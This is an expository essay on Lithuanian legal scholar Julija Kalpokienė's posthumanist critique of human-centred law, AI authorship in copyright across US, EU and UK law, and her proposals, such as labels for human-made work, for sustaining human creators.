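# Julija Kalpokienė on posthumanism, AI and legal personhood

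## Who Julija Kalpokienė is, and the ideas her argument uses

Julija Kalpokienė is a Lithuanian lawyer and legal scholar who works on technology, copyright and artificial intelligence. She and Ignas Kalpokas, a communication scholar at her university, have drawn on posthumanist philosophy to question law that treats the human being as the standard for every legal subject. Their test case is art made by AI. Courts already have to decide whether a work can have a non-human author, and lawyers have argued since a 2017 European Parliament resolution over whether some AI systems should have a legal status of their own.

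### Career and publications

Kalpokienė came to the subject from legal practice. According to Vytautas Magnus University's profile *Kalpokienė, Julija*, she has worked in law firms since 2014, first in Nottingham and from 2016 in Kaunas. Her work there has covered disputes, intellectual property, data protection and privacy, mostly for business clients. She began a doctorate in the university's law faculty in 2020 and helped to teach its technology law course. In 2021–2022 she held a junior placement at the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, an organisation that works on how national laws apply to an internet that crosses borders.

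In June 2023, while still a doctoral student, she told Alkas.lt (2023), a Lithuanian news site, that lawmakers should give careful thought to having AI rules and to the strategy and tools they choose for regulation. She advised people worried about their jobs to improve their technological literacy.

She had her doctorate by the end of the following year. The University of Strathclyde's *Law, Human Creativity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the notice for her book launch in Glasgow that December, calls her Dr Kalpokienė. It describes her as a practising lawyer in technology regulation and intellectual property, and as a lecturer and junior research fellow at Vytautas Magnus University. The author note that a bookseller prints with the 2026 paperback lists the same fellowship and much the same courses. This suggests her position has not changed, but the evidence is weak because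 publishers often reuse author notes from the hardback.

Her posthumanist ideas appear mainly in her work with Kalpokas. He took his doctorate at Nottingham and has been an associate professor since 2019 (Vytautas Magnus University, *Kalpokas, Ignas*). In *Deepfakes*, Kalpokas and Kalpokiene (2022) assess AI-generated imitations of real people. (Her English-language publishers usually drop the dot from her name.) They discuss the technique's creative uses in film, advertising and painting alongside the familiar threats, review existing and planned legislation, and then consider the whole subject within a philosophical framework taken mostly from posthumanism. They argue against human-centred law in a joint article on AI and art.

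The two also edited *Intelligent and Autonomous* (Kalpokas and Kalpokiene, 2023), a volume of essays on the mismatch between human values and the values inherent in technology. Kalpokas alone wrote the opening chapter, on whether anthropocentrism has become unsustainable, and Kalpokienė wrote the closing chapter, on value problems and practical challenges of digital technologies. The opening chapter's theme is close to that of the joint article, but the chapter is evidence only of Kalpokas's views.

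Routledge published her only book as sole author, *Law, Human Creativity and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024. It is about how law can keep encouraging people to create when copyright, state funding and tax rules no longer do so well enough. Her university lists it under the Lithuanian title *Teisė, žmonių kūrybiškumas ir generatyvinis dirbtinis intelektas* (2024). Her only publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to be the paperback (Kalpokiene, 2026), which Routledge issued on 22 May 2026.

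In the joint work, Kalpokienė questions the privileged place of the human being in law, but in her own book she wants the law to do more for human creators in particular. These positions appear to conflict. Whether they really do depends on what "human-centred" means, which in turn depends on how lawyers use the word "person".

### Persons and things

When a dog bites a neighbour or a car's brakes fail, the victim sues a person, such as the owner, driver or manufacturer, because the law treats dogs and cars as things. Legal theorists usually assume that everything is either a person or a thing. Kurki (2023), a legal philosopher at Helsinki, calls this division the "Orthodox Inventory" in the survey *Legal Personhood*. A legal person is usually defined as anyone or anything that holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties. Most lawyers use "legal subject" to mean the same thing, and "legal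 subjectivity" is the status of being one.

In a 2014 case about a chimpanzee, a New York court held that a legal person must be able to bear duties as well as hold rights, and that chimpanzees fail this test. Kurki objects that infants would fail it too. Yet every modern Western legal system counts infants as persons. An infant can own a house, and a guardian can sue in the infant's name if someone damages it. Kurki calls this passive legal personhood. Adults who make their own contracts and answer for their own wrongs have active legal personhood. Newborns are legal persons without being able to reason, which weakens the case for excluding other beings because they cannot reason.

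The strict division between persons and things, under which nothing can be both, came from Renaissance legal scholars and later German thinkers, including Kant and Hegel. Lawyers often trace it to an earlier source, the Roman jurist Gaius, who arranged his textbook under persons, things and actions. Kurki thinks this is a misreading and points out that Gaius discussed slaves under both persons and things. Slaves in the American South did not fit the division well either, because they were property for most purposes but the criminal law held them responsible as persons.

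Kurki departs from common usage by calling anything with some legal rights a "subject" and reserving "person" for something with a much fuller set. This distinction goes with Kurki's own "bundle theory" of personhood. Animals protected by welfare statutes can then be legal subjects without being legal persons.

Companies are the standard example of a legal person that is not human. Roman law already allowed cities to own property and make contracts in their own name. Medieval monks could not own property, so someone else had to own their monastery's land. Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies to be fictional persons, which could hold assets but not be excommunicated. People form companies today for equally practical reasons. Kurki imagines a vet called Mary who sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to keep her practice's debts separate from her private money. Nothing physical changes at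 the surgery, but the law now recognises a second holder of rights and duties, and Mary can sign contracts either for herself or for the company.

Some theorists hold that an organised group is a real agent, distinct from its members, and that incorporation only gives it legal recognition. Others regard the company as a legal invention. The nineteenth-century German jurist Savigny held a version of the second view. He thought that only human beings are real persons, because only they have inner freedom, and that the law treats a company as if it were one. On his view, the human being is still the standard for personhood. On either view, people act for the company, as Mary does when she signs for Mary Inc. The company therefore shows that law can give rights and duties to something that is not human, but it is much less clear that it supports the same treatment for an AI system acting with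 no human behind it.

This reflects a disagreement between legalists and realists that Kurki takes from the legal theorist Ngaire Naffine. Legalists think that "person" is a technical device with no natural limits, so the law can apply it to anything. Realists think the law should recognise persons who already exist in the world, namely beings that reason, or feel, or have some special worth. A legalist would therefore ask only whether it would be useful to give an AI system the status, while a realist would ask what the system is like. Posthumanists doubt that the self-contained, rational human being whom many realists have in mind ever existed.

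### Posthumanism and transhumanism

Anthropocentrism is the view that the human being is the centre and measure of value, agency or law. Posthumanists deny that humans are separate from, and ranked above, animals, things and machines. Donna Haraway, N. Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti are three of the best-known posthumanist authors. In *The Monstrous Posthuman*, Bobaru (2026) applies an idea from each to the legal subject. Neither their ideas nor Bobaru's applications should be taken as Kalpokienė's own position.

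Haraway's cyborg is a fusion of organism and machine. People whose bodies and working lives are already bound up with technology are cyborgs in her sense, and nobody can say exactly where the human part of them stops. According to Bobaru, law is still based on the idea of a stable and biologically bounded human being, so it depends on a boundary that Haraway thinks no longer exists.

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), Hayles describes the subject as "an amalgam", a collection of different material and informational parts whose boundaries keep shifting. Her description fits well when a doctor reaches a diagnosis with the help of software and neither would have reached it alone. The law of negligence is harder to apply to this case because it requires attributing any mistake to a discrete, accountable unit.

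Braidotti emphasizes ethics. In *The Posthuman* (2013), she argues for a wider sense of interconnection between the self and others, including non-human and "earth" others. Someone who starts from this view will care less about whether a being is autonomous and more about what it depends on and what depends on it.

Bobaru concludes that this shift in ethics demands a matching change in law, which is a large step. A reader could accept everything Braidotti says about interconnection and still want a faulty robot's manufacturer to be liable, because facts about how beings depend on each other do not settle who should hold which rights. A legalist could also reply that if the legal person is only a device, it was never meant to describe human beings, so its inaccuracy is no objection. That reply goes too far because, as Kurki notes, people also use "legal personhood" to mean the assumptions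 that an area of law makes about human beings, such as criminal law's assumption that defendants are rational agents. Those assumptions can be false, and Hayles's criticism applies directly to them. Bobaru's demand is still fairly modest, since Bobaru does not want law to admit every artificial being as it stands and expects any change to be slow.

Other legal scholars have used the same ideas, so Kalpokienė and Kalpokas's work belongs to a small but active literature. Walckiers (2026), in *Posthuman and Relational Approaches in Law*, criticises the way law separates humans from non-humans and subjects from objects, and proposes mapping the relations between them instead. *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* applies this criticism to the European Union's AI Act, arguing that the Act's "human-centric" approach is an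 outdated humanism that hinders the Act's own goals.

Transhumanism differs from posthumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, giving them longer lives, sharper minds and perhaps an existence outside the body. Tzimas (2025), in *Legal anthropocentrism at crossroads*, traces this to the Enlightenment, because transhumanists trust human reason to master nature, including human nature. Posthumanists, whom Tzimas prefers to call "post-anthropocentrists", break with that tradition and reject the superiority it gave humans.

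The vocabulary is easy to confuse because transhumanists use "posthuman" for the beings they hope humans will become, some of them wholly synthetic. Tzimas is mainly concerned with such beings, and looks for legal principles that would keep law centred on humans if they came to exist. Kalpokienė and Kalpokas's argument about art doesn't depend on anything so remote, since software that makes pictures is enough to raise it.

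### Recognition and protection

Tzimas argues that a legal system can recognise non-human persons and still be anthropocentric, and this seems right. Many legal systems now treat animals or parts of nature as subjects of law, but they remain human-centred as long as they firmly separate humans from everything else and rank humans highest. They do this without defining the human being. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, uses the phrase "human family" without explaining who belongs to it, so readers are expected to know. Tzimas sees this shared assumption about who counts as human as a source of legal certainty, and thinks that losing it would endanger the coherence of the law.

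Copyright is an example of such law. Stephen Thaler, who developed an AI system called the Creativity Machine, tried to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the machine as its sole author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused because it takes copyright to cover only what a human being has created. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, as The IPKat's *Is authorship inherently anthropocentric?* (2026) reports.

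This human authorship requirement is human-centred both in whom it recognises and in whom it protects. A machine cannot count as an author, and the law protects human creators' work against copying but lets anyone copy a picture without a human author. Although the rule favours human creators as a class, it denied a human being, Thaler, the rights he wanted for himself.

The law can also protect something without recognising it. Animal welfare statutes protect some animals from cruelty, but Kurki observes that typical Western legal systems still do not count animals as persons. Similarly, a copyright statute could protect a machine-made picture and give all the rights in it to a human being or a company, without giving the machine any recognition. Thaler's application followed this approach only in part, because it kept the ownership for him but insisted that the machine was the author.

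## The case against human-centred law, argued from AI art

*Creative encounters of a posthuman kind: anthropocentric law, artificial intelligence, and art*, published by Kalpokienė and Kalpokas in *Technology in Society* in 2023, uses AI art to challenge human-centred law. Art suits a posthumanist argument because copyright law has to identify an author, and lawyers have often pictured the author as one person who has an idea and then carries it out. That person closely resembles the self-contained, rational human being whose existence posthumanists doubt.

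The four-step argument below is a reconstruction from general posthumanist ideas and copyright law, so it should not be quoted as Kalpokienė and Kalpokas's own.

1. Creativity happens between a person and other things. Artists work with materials, tools and earlier art, and the result usually has features that the artist did not plan.
2. The single human author is a legal idea, not a plain description of how people make art. Copyright law picks out one contributor, or a few, and treats the whole work as theirs.
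3. An AI system can shape a picture more than its user does. Someone who asks for "a lighthouse in a storm" does not choose the height of the waves or where the light falls.
4. Lawmakers who ask only which human being made a picture will therefore misdescribe many pictures. They should stop using the human being as the only measure of authorship.

The claims about creativity and about the legal idea of the author are fairly easy to accept. The British artist Andy Goldsworthy made *Red Wall* by applying wet, iron-rich clay to a gallery wall, and the clay formed the pattern of cracks as it dried. Moruzzi (2026) gives this example in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, but thinks that current AI systems cannot be authors. Moruzzi still agrees that authorship is not a natural kind, as gold is, and cites the French philosopher Michel Foucault's view that texts acquired real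 authors only when the authorities could punish somebody for them.

AI's part in making a picture is more contentious. In *On the Question of the Possibility to Replace the Human with Technology*, Markuckas rejects the view that AI can replace humans as creators, a view he finds in a culture shaped by posthumanist ideas. The four steps require only the weaker claim that an AI system contributes something no human chose, which is plainly true.

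Cameras also contribute to the works made with them, yet in 1884 the US Supreme Court held that Napoleon Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde, because he had chosen the costume, the pose and the lighting. Someone who wants the law to recognise an AI system's contribution therefore has to explain how the system differs from a camera or from wet clay. A thoroughgoing posthumanist might answer that it doesn't differ, and that the clay deserves more credit too. That answer is consistent, but it makes AI much less special than using it as the test case suggests.

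### What the law should conclude

If lawmakers stopped treating the human being as the only measure of authorship, they could let an AI system be an author, give it some narrower legal status, or rethink their idea of the legal subject while leaving machines without any rights. The joint article's title is compatible with all three. The four steps alone support only rethinking the legal subject, because something can contribute to a work without being fit to hold rights in it.

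Kalpokienė's later writing fits this modest reading best. The abstract of her 2024 book, *Teisė, žmonių kūrybiškumas ir generatyvinis dirbtinis intelektas*, describes AI as able to "enhance human performance" but also as creating difficulties for "human authors". Someone who wanted machines to replace human authors would probably not put it like that. But she wrote the book alone and for a different purpose, so it is weak evidence of what the two of them meant a year earlier.

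Kalpokas has also written about the wider theory on his own. The subtitle of *The Posthuman*, a chapter in his book *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman* (2021), includes both "false centrisms" and "flat ontology". Philosophers use "flat ontology" for the view that no kind of thing exists more fully than any other. His 2023 chapter *Unsustainable Anthropocentrism* has a similar theme. A flat ontology would remove one reason for reserving authorship to humans, that they rank above other things, but it would not give a court a way to decide who owns a picture.

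Other writers who use posthumanist language have reached very different legal conclusions. Geddes (2024), in *How Art Became Posthuman*, wants the US Congress to shield people who use generative AI from liability for infringement. One option is to presume that users authored what they generate. That would give more rights to humans and none to machines. *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* goes much further and proposes an "ontocentric" jurisprudence, centred on being in general.

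A posthumanist could also conclude that nobody should own a machine-made picture and that it belongs in a cultural commons. This seems to follow more naturally from posthumanist premises than AI authorship does. If copyright is wrong to credit a shared process to one sovereign creator, then naming the machine as author repeats the mistake and changes only who benefits. Thaler's attempt to register the Creativity Machine as an author is open to this criticism.

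### One picture under three laws

Suppose Rasa, an illustrator, types "a lighthouse in a storm, like an old engraving" into an image generator. It returns four pictures, and she keeps one without changing it.

In the United States the picture probably has no author. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided on 18 March 2025. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being", and it called human authorship "a bedrock requirement", as IAI's *Big Tech is wrong* reports. The court also relied on the Act's wording, which mentions machines only as tools for reproducing or perceiving works.

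Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". According to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026), the Court refused to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices can still take up the human authorship requirement in a later case.

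The Thaler ruling excludes the machine as author, but it does not decide whether Rasa is an author. Older cases about people who instruct other people are more useful on that question. One US court treated a man as the author of a map that a printer had drawn for him, because he had directed the work in specific detail. Another refused to treat a promoter as the author of an animation when he had supplied only a general brief and kept a right of approval. Rasa's prompt is much closer to the general brief. The US Copyright Office took a similar view of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. It protected the text and layout, which were human work, but not the raw images.

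European Union law probably leads to the same result under a different test. The EU's Court of Justice treats a work as protected if it is the "author's own intellectual creation". In a 2011 case about a portrait photograph, it explained that authors meet this test by making free and creative choices that give the work a "personal touch". Rasa made a few such choices in her prompt and one more when she picked a picture, but hardly any of them determined what the picture looks like. Italy made the human element explicit in October 2025. Its copyright statute now protects works of "human" ingenuity, including those made with AI tools, if they result from the author's intellectual work.

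In the United Kingdom, Rasa is probably the author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated works where "there is no human author", and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for producing the work as its author. With generative AI, this will usually be the person who enters the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*.

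The UK Government reviewed this rule, alongside those on AI training, in its March 2026 *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers intend to remove protection from wholly computer-generated works because "copyright should focus on human creativity", but Artquest's *Copyright and AI progress* reports that they have put off the change while they monitor how people use the rule. Moruzzi's article, published in November 2026, still describes section 9(3) as current law.

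The British rule is awkward for both sides of the argument. Parliament accepted decades ago that a work without a human author can still deserve copyright, so a copyright system can work without requiring human authorship. But Parliament saw no need to give the computer any standing, and deemed a human being to be the author instead.

The American position is more vulnerable to posthumanist criticism when a work combines human and AI contributions. A court that finds no human author behind Thaler's picture describes its origin accurately enough. But an artist who spends a week repeatedly prompting an AI, repainting its output and feeding the result back in must tell the Copyright Office which parts the AI generated and claim only the rest. Hayles's "amalgam" describes such a picture well, and there may be no accurate way to separate the two contributions.

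### Whether copyright is human-centred at all

In *Posthuman Copyright*, Blaszczyk, a research fellow at the University of Michigan Law School, rejects the posthumanist argument's assumption that copyright puts human authors at its centre. Blaszczyk argues that human authorship is an ideology to which the law is "only nominally faithful", and that copyright has served powerful corporations better than authors for over a century. On this account, courts and the Copyright Office now praise human creativity because copyright has lost public trust and needs a justification that people will accept.

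Much of the evidence comes from legal doctrine. US law requires only a "modicum of creativity", and it can treat a company as the author of what its employees make. The appeals court in Thaler's case left room for copyright in works that people make with AI. Blaszczyk therefore expects the line between unprotected AI-generated works and protected AI-assisted works to be "practically symbolic". In a slide summary, Blaszczyk puts it more strongly: "Arguably, little, if anything, is non-human authored."

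If this is right, the human-centred law that Kalpokienė and Kalpokas criticise is partly an illusion. If lawmakers gave up the rhetoric of human authorship, the same companies would still hold the same rights. After the Thaler case, a writer on the IPKat blog raised the related question of "whether authorship was ever really about creativity".

Blaszczyk overstates the point in two respects. First, corporate authorship shows that a company can own a work from the start, but a human employee still has to create it. The Thaler court rejected an attempt to use the rule for employers to avoid this requirement, because that rule only transfers ownership of works that are already copyrightable. Second, the human authorship requirement does have effects. It prevented Thaler from registering his work, and it means that any American can copy Rasa's picture. Blaszczyk's claim about who benefits is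 stronger, because a requirement that blocks some claims to machine-made pictures can still do very little for a working illustrator's income.

Blaszczyk's remedy is also not posthumanist, despite the title. *A Response to Post Humanist Copyright Paper by Matt Blaszczyk*, a reply on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, quotes a call for copyright to adopt "a truly humanist set of goals". This is closer to the proposals for supporting human creators in Kalpokienė's book than to a case against human-centred law. Someone could hold both views by arguing that the law should drop its flattering picture of the author and do more for the people who make art.

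### Authorship as responsibility

Moruzzi defends excluding current AI systems from authorship without relying on human superiority. On this account, the author is the one who can answer for a work, and copyright law already presupposes three conditions for being one. The author must have intended to make a certain kind of work, and that intention must help explain why the result is of that kind. The author must have guided the features that matter, though not every detail. The work must also express a standpoint that other people can attribute to the author and ask the author to defend.

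A dry lakebed can crack into the same pattern as Goldsworthy's wall, but nobody can answer for it. Goldsworthy can explain why he used that clay and brought it indoors, and there is somebody to hold to account if the installation damages the gallery. Moruzzi treats the conditions as matters of degree, so a street photographer with little control over events can still be an author. A macaque that set off a photographer's camera in Indonesia met none of the conditions because it had not set out to take a picture. A case about the macaque reached a US appeals court in 2018.

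Some critics say that refusing authorship to AI is mere "human exceptionalism". Moruzzi replies that "human" in the legal rule is a proxy for these capacities, and that a machine with all of them could be an author. Current systems do not qualify as authors because nobody has shown that they have all of these capacities.

The conditions about intention and control are not decisive. Moruzzi considers the view of the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that ChatGPT already has beliefs, goals and plans, and replies that this would not show that its intentions explain why its output is a sonnet. But if a system has goals and someone asks it for a sonnet, its aim of writing one is the obvious explanation. On control, Moruzzi imagines a robot plasterer that manages the clay and humidity more finely than Goldsworthy could, and says that its control still depends on the humans who calibrate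 and supervise it. But an apprentice's control depends on a teacher in a similar way. The argument therefore rests mostly on answerability. When an AI system produces something defamatory, people pursue its developers or users, because demanding an apology or damages from the model would be pointless.

The law does not always require humans to meet these conditions. In 1951 a US appeals court remarked that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder might make an accidental variation and then adopt it as their own. Moruzzi could reply that adopting the accident is a way of taking responsibility for it. Moruzzi also accepts that someone who gives a generic prompt and selects one result may plausibly claim to be its author on that basis. But Rasa did that with her lighthouse. The American refusal to protect her picture is hard to justify if adoption is enough, and if it isn't, the copyist seems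 to get credit only for being human.

An AI system that met all of Moruzzi's conditions would still not qualify under the Thaler ruling or Italian law, because both specify "human". A posthumanist can fairly object to that wording, and Moruzzi's reasoning supports the objection.

The other half of the posthumanist case, against the solitary author, has less force here. Moruzzi draws on the legal scholars Carys Craig and Ian Kerr, who regard authorship as a form of communication that "necessarily occurs in the domain of relatedness". Craig and Kerr also reject the idea of the lone genius, but they still exclude machines from authorship because they think an audience must have someone to communicate with. A posthumanist therefore has to argue that relations without an answerable party can also ground authorship. Braidotti's ethics of interconnection might support concern for parties that are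 not answerable, but that would not by itself justify an exclusive right to stop other people copying a picture.

Moruzzi adds practical objections to making AI systems authors. Legal rewards do not lead these systems to create more, and their owners would exercise any rights the systems held. Courts would have to decide which version of a constantly updated system had made a given picture. The number of generated works could fill the public domain with private claims, many of them held by a few technology firms. These objections do not count against a posthumanist who would leave such pictures in a commons. Moruzzi favours nearly the same outcome, with a work in the public domain when no human contributed enough to be its author.

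## Her proposals for protecting human creativity by law

If machine-made pictures fall into the public domain, anyone can use them for free, and illustrators have to sell their own drawings in competition with them. Kalpokienė's solo writing is about people in that position. In a June 2023 interview published by Alkas.lt, *J. Kalpokienė* (2023), she said the doctorate that became her 2024 book aimed to find legal measures that would slow any fall in the number of human creators and preserve their skills. When she started in 2020, she said, few people saw AI as a serious threat to human creativity. Tools such as DALL-E and ChatGPT changed that, because they needed no large investment and anyone with a smartphone could use them.

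### Why copyright, grants and tax relief fall short

The English abstract of her book, *Teisė, žmonių kūrybiškumas ir generatyvinis dirbtinis intelektas*, calls copyright, state funding and tax regimes "inadequate in the age of AI". The Lithuanian abstract says more specifically that copyright and state funding no longer provide effective financial incentives. The University of Strathclyde's announcement of her book launch said only that copyright "may be insufficient".

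The complaint is therefore about money. In her interview, she says that people who want a text or a tune can now generate one instead of buying it from someone who makes them for a living. She has no doubt that this makes it harder to earn a living from creative work. She does not expect AI to push people out of the labour market altogether, and mentions a new demand for people who can write good prompts. But writing prompts is a different skill from drawing, and demand for prompt writers will not preserve the skill of drawing.

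Kalpokienė does not explain her reasoning on each of the three instruments in the abstract or the interview, so the explanation below is a reconstruction based on how the instruments work.

Copyright lets Rasa stop people from copying her drawing of a lighthouse, but they can still generate a different lighthouse in much the same style, because copyright protects particular works, not styles. Her right is worth only what buyers will pay to have her picture instead of another one, so cheap substitutes can make it nearly worthless even if nobody infringes it. Senftleben (2023), in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, predicts such "substitution effects" in fields from journalism to music and the visual arts.

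The human authorship requirement helps Rasa with some customers. A film studio that wants exclusive rights in a poster has a reason to hire her, because it may be unable to stop rivals from copying an AI-generated one. A café that needs a picture for its menu has no such reason. The studio might instead use AI and hide it. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that copyright law is partly responsible for producers' financial reasons to hide AI's role in their work.

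State funding does not depend on sales, so it avoids the problem of cheap substitutes. But grants that used to top up artists' earnings would have to replace much of them, which would require a larger budget. Tax relief is weaker still, because an exemption for artistic income is worth nothing to an artist who has lost that income. Kalpokienė's chapter on public support is titled "Subsidising Humans – Can It Work?" Judging by the abstract, she concludes that it does not work well enough in its present form, which leaves open the possibility that a larger or better designed subsidy could.

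### A label for work made without AI

Kalpokienė's most definite proposal in the interview is a label certifying that a human author made a work without AI. She seems to have kept the idea, since *Law, Human Creativity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* has a chapter called "Designations and Strengthening Consumer Protection: To the Rescue of Human Authors".

A label could help with what economists call the lemons problem, named after used cars with hidden faults. If buyers cannot tell a hand-drawn picture from a generated one, they will not pay extra for the hand-drawn one, even if they prefer it. Illustrators who need the higher price then leave the market. A label that buyers trust would let those who care about human work find it and pay for it.

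She did not tell Alkas.lt who should run the scheme. It could be a ministry, a private certifier, or one of the societies that already collect royalties for authors. Creators would probably pay a fee and pass it on to buyers through higher prices, so the label would cost taxpayers little. It would not help creators much if their customers don't care whether a person made a picture. Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* describes creators who already label their work as purely human-made, which requires no new law. Legislation could add a common definition and a penalty for false labels, which is presumably why her chapter combines designations with consumer protection.

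Read literally, "without AI" excludes even minor uses of AI. If Rasa drew her lighthouse by hand, scanned it and had an AI tool remove a smudge, American copyright would still protect the drawing, but she could not use the label. Few professional illustrators could promise never to use such a tool, so hardly any could use the label, and it would not slow the decline that worries Kalpokienė.

The EU's AI Act may offer a way round this. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a form software can read, but exempts tools that do not substantially alter what the user puts in. *In praise of authentication* (De Cooman, 2025) treats this as a rule of origin, the kind of rule customs officers use to decide which country a product comes from. A label for human work could borrow the exemption, and Rasa could then remove her smudge. Somebody would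 still have to decide when an alteration becomes substantial. For an artist who repeatedly repaints AI output, that will be as hard as it already is in copyright.

Kalpokienė said in 2023 that the tools for recognising AI output were not fully accurate, and that generators become harder to detect as the tools improve. She called this a vicious circle and cited it, along with the slowness of lawmaking, as a reason why measures like the label might have to wait.

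Buyers need the label most when they cannot tell human work from machine work, but that is also when cheating is hardest for a certifier to detect. The certifier could ask for evidence of how the artist worked, such as sketches, layered files or a film of the drawing process, but this would take up honest creators' time, and dishonest ones could generate plausible sketches. The AI Act at least makes the companies that provide the software responsible for marking its output. The two rules could work together, but a missing AI mark would not prove that a person made the picture, because people can remove marks or use software that never added them.

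### Getting companies to pay

Another chapter of her book is titled "Human Creativity as Part of ESG and CSR". ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance standards by which investors judge companies, and CSR for corporate social responsibility, the commitments companies make beyond what the law requires. The title suggests that she wants to involve companies and investors. The following example only illustrates how such a scheme might work.

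A bank could publish the share of its advertising budget that it spends on human illustrators, writers and musicians, just as it publishes its carbon emissions. The bank would bear the cost and pass some of it on to customers and shareholders. It could identify whom it hired from its invoices, without examining any pictures. But the invoices would not show whether an illustrator had used an image generator, so the measure would support people in creative jobs more reliably than the skill of drawing.

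Kalpokienė has herself identified the main danger in relying on companies' goodwill, which is "ethics washing", where companies make ethical declarations to avoid real control. Boichenko (2024), a Ukrainian philosopher, reports this warning from her chapter "Value Problems and Practical Challenges of Contemporary Digital Technologies" in a review of *Intelligent and Autonomous* that has the same title as the book. Kalpokienė wants transparency, accountability and human rights to be central to any strategy for regulating digital technology, and calls for a global dialogue between governments, companies and civil society. By that standard, a bank's promise to "support human creativity" is worth very little. Published spending figures that an auditor can check would be better, and a legal duty to publish them would be better still.

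In the interview she also mentioned financial incentives for creators, without saying who should fund them. State funding would come from taxpayers. Senftleben instead proposes a levy on AI output, with the money going to social and cultural funds that improve human authors' living and working conditions. This proposal is not Kalpokienė's, but it fits her aims well. Senftleben argues that such a levy would not weaken Europe's AI sector, whereas payments for the use of works in training might. This is plausible, since a developer can avoid a charge on training by training its models elsewhere, but cannot so easily avoid a charge on what it sells in Europe.

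The levy also needs much less investigation than the label, because the authorities would charge AI companies directly and the funds could support illustrators without anyone having to certify each picture. One drawback is that the money depends on AI companies doing well. If the levy discouraged people from using AI, the funds would shrink, although human creators would then need them less.

### Acting too early or too late

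Kalpokienė was wary of regulation in general. She told Alkas.lt that a state or region that regulates too quickly and strictly can become less competitive, because its rules may slow or ban a technology, but that waiting too long can harm human rights and create inequality. National or regional rules may achieve little anyway, because AI crosses borders.

These warnings are more useful for choosing between measures than for deciding when to act, since together they could justify almost any timetable. A voluntary label bans nothing, and a government can drop it if nobody applies. A national grant reaches the artists it is meant for even if other countries do nothing. By contrast, a quota forcing Lithuanian publishers to use human illustrators would raise their costs at once, and readers could still buy foreign books with generated pictures. Most of the measures she names are mild, which fits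 her caution, but they may be too weak to keep many people in creative work.

### Favouring human creators without making humans the measure of law

All these proposals favour human beings, which is in tension with the attack on human-centred law that Kalpokienė co-wrote. *Intelligent and Autonomous* contains a similar contrast. In Boichenko's account, Kalpokas opens the volume by stressing how violent and exploitative anthropocentrism is, and Kalpokienė ends it by calling for human rights to be a central principle. The two may disagree, but that explanation works less well for the joint article on AI and art, because she co-wrote it.

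The best way to reconcile the two positions is to separate what the law protects from whom it recognises. Human creative skill is arguably a public good, meaning it benefits many people who never pay for it. Someone who learns to draw from older illustrators' books benefits from a tradition that picture buyers kept alive. The law can support that tradition without holding that only humans can be legal subjects, just as a government can fund television in Welsh without implying anything about the rights of people who speak English.

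Kalpokienė's comments to Alkas.lt fit this argument well, though she does not make it in the interview or in the abstract of her book. She described regulation as a possible means of preserving certain skills. Having a human creator may not be very competitive in future, she said, but "we as a society" may see value in it. She allowed that society might one day decide it does not need human creativity and leave the work to AI, provided people had first discussed the question and weighed the dangers. Someone who believed that the law must always put humans first would probably not accept that outcome.

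Chess gives some support to her hope that people will value human skill even when machines surpass it. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, yet people still learn the game and follow human tournaments. But spectators at a tournament can see who is playing, whereas someone who buys a picture usually sees only the result. Online chess, where nobody can see the players, has a persistent problem with people secretly using computers.

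The idea that societies should choose is also prominent in *Societies at an AI Crossroads*, the book she published with Kalpokas in 2025, which includes a chapter called "(Re)Locating the Author: AI and Creativity". Vytautas Magnus University's *A Book by VMU Researchers on Societies at an AI Crossroads* explains that they reject the idea that technological progress is inevitable and treat AI as a series of decisions, for example between efficiency and the protection of social diversity. Her critique and her proposals thus both oppose the assumption that people must adapt to whatever technology makes possible, though this does not settle who can be a legal subject.

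The reconciliation leaves two difficulties. The first is that humans still decide what the law protects. If the law supports human creativity because a human society values it, human preferences remain the standard, and a thoroughgoing posthumanist would say that little has changed. Kalpokienė could reply that somebody has to decide and that only humans vote. That is a fair answer for a legislator, but it accepts one kind of anthropocentrism as unavoidable.

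The other difficulty is more practical and affects the label most. Posthumanists doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the human part of a work from the technological part, but certifying a work as free of AI requires that separation. She could avoid the problem by treating the label as a rule about tools. Buyers understand "hand-knitted" to mean that nobody used a knitting machine, not that the knitter worked without needles or patterns. The certifier would need a list of permitted software and would have to revise it every year or two as ordinary drawing programs gained new AI features.

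## Where the argument stands in the debate on electronic personhood

Lawmakers first proposed electronic personhood to address who should pay when a machine that acts on its own causes damage, whereas disputes over AI art are mainly about who may own a picture. Kalpokienė and Kalpokas's criticism of human-centred law is relevant to both.

### The 2017 resolution and its aftermath

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to consider new civil law rules on robots. The options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The most controversial was a "specific legal status for robots" in the long run, under which the most advanced machines could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

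Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, mentions the resolution alongside Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia in the same year, and dismisses such gestures as publicity stunts. The label fits Sophia's citizenship but is harsh on Parliament, which was asking a serious question about liability. Still, the resolution was only a request. Bobaru describes the proposal as "eventually withdrawn", but the Commission never drafted a bill to withdraw.

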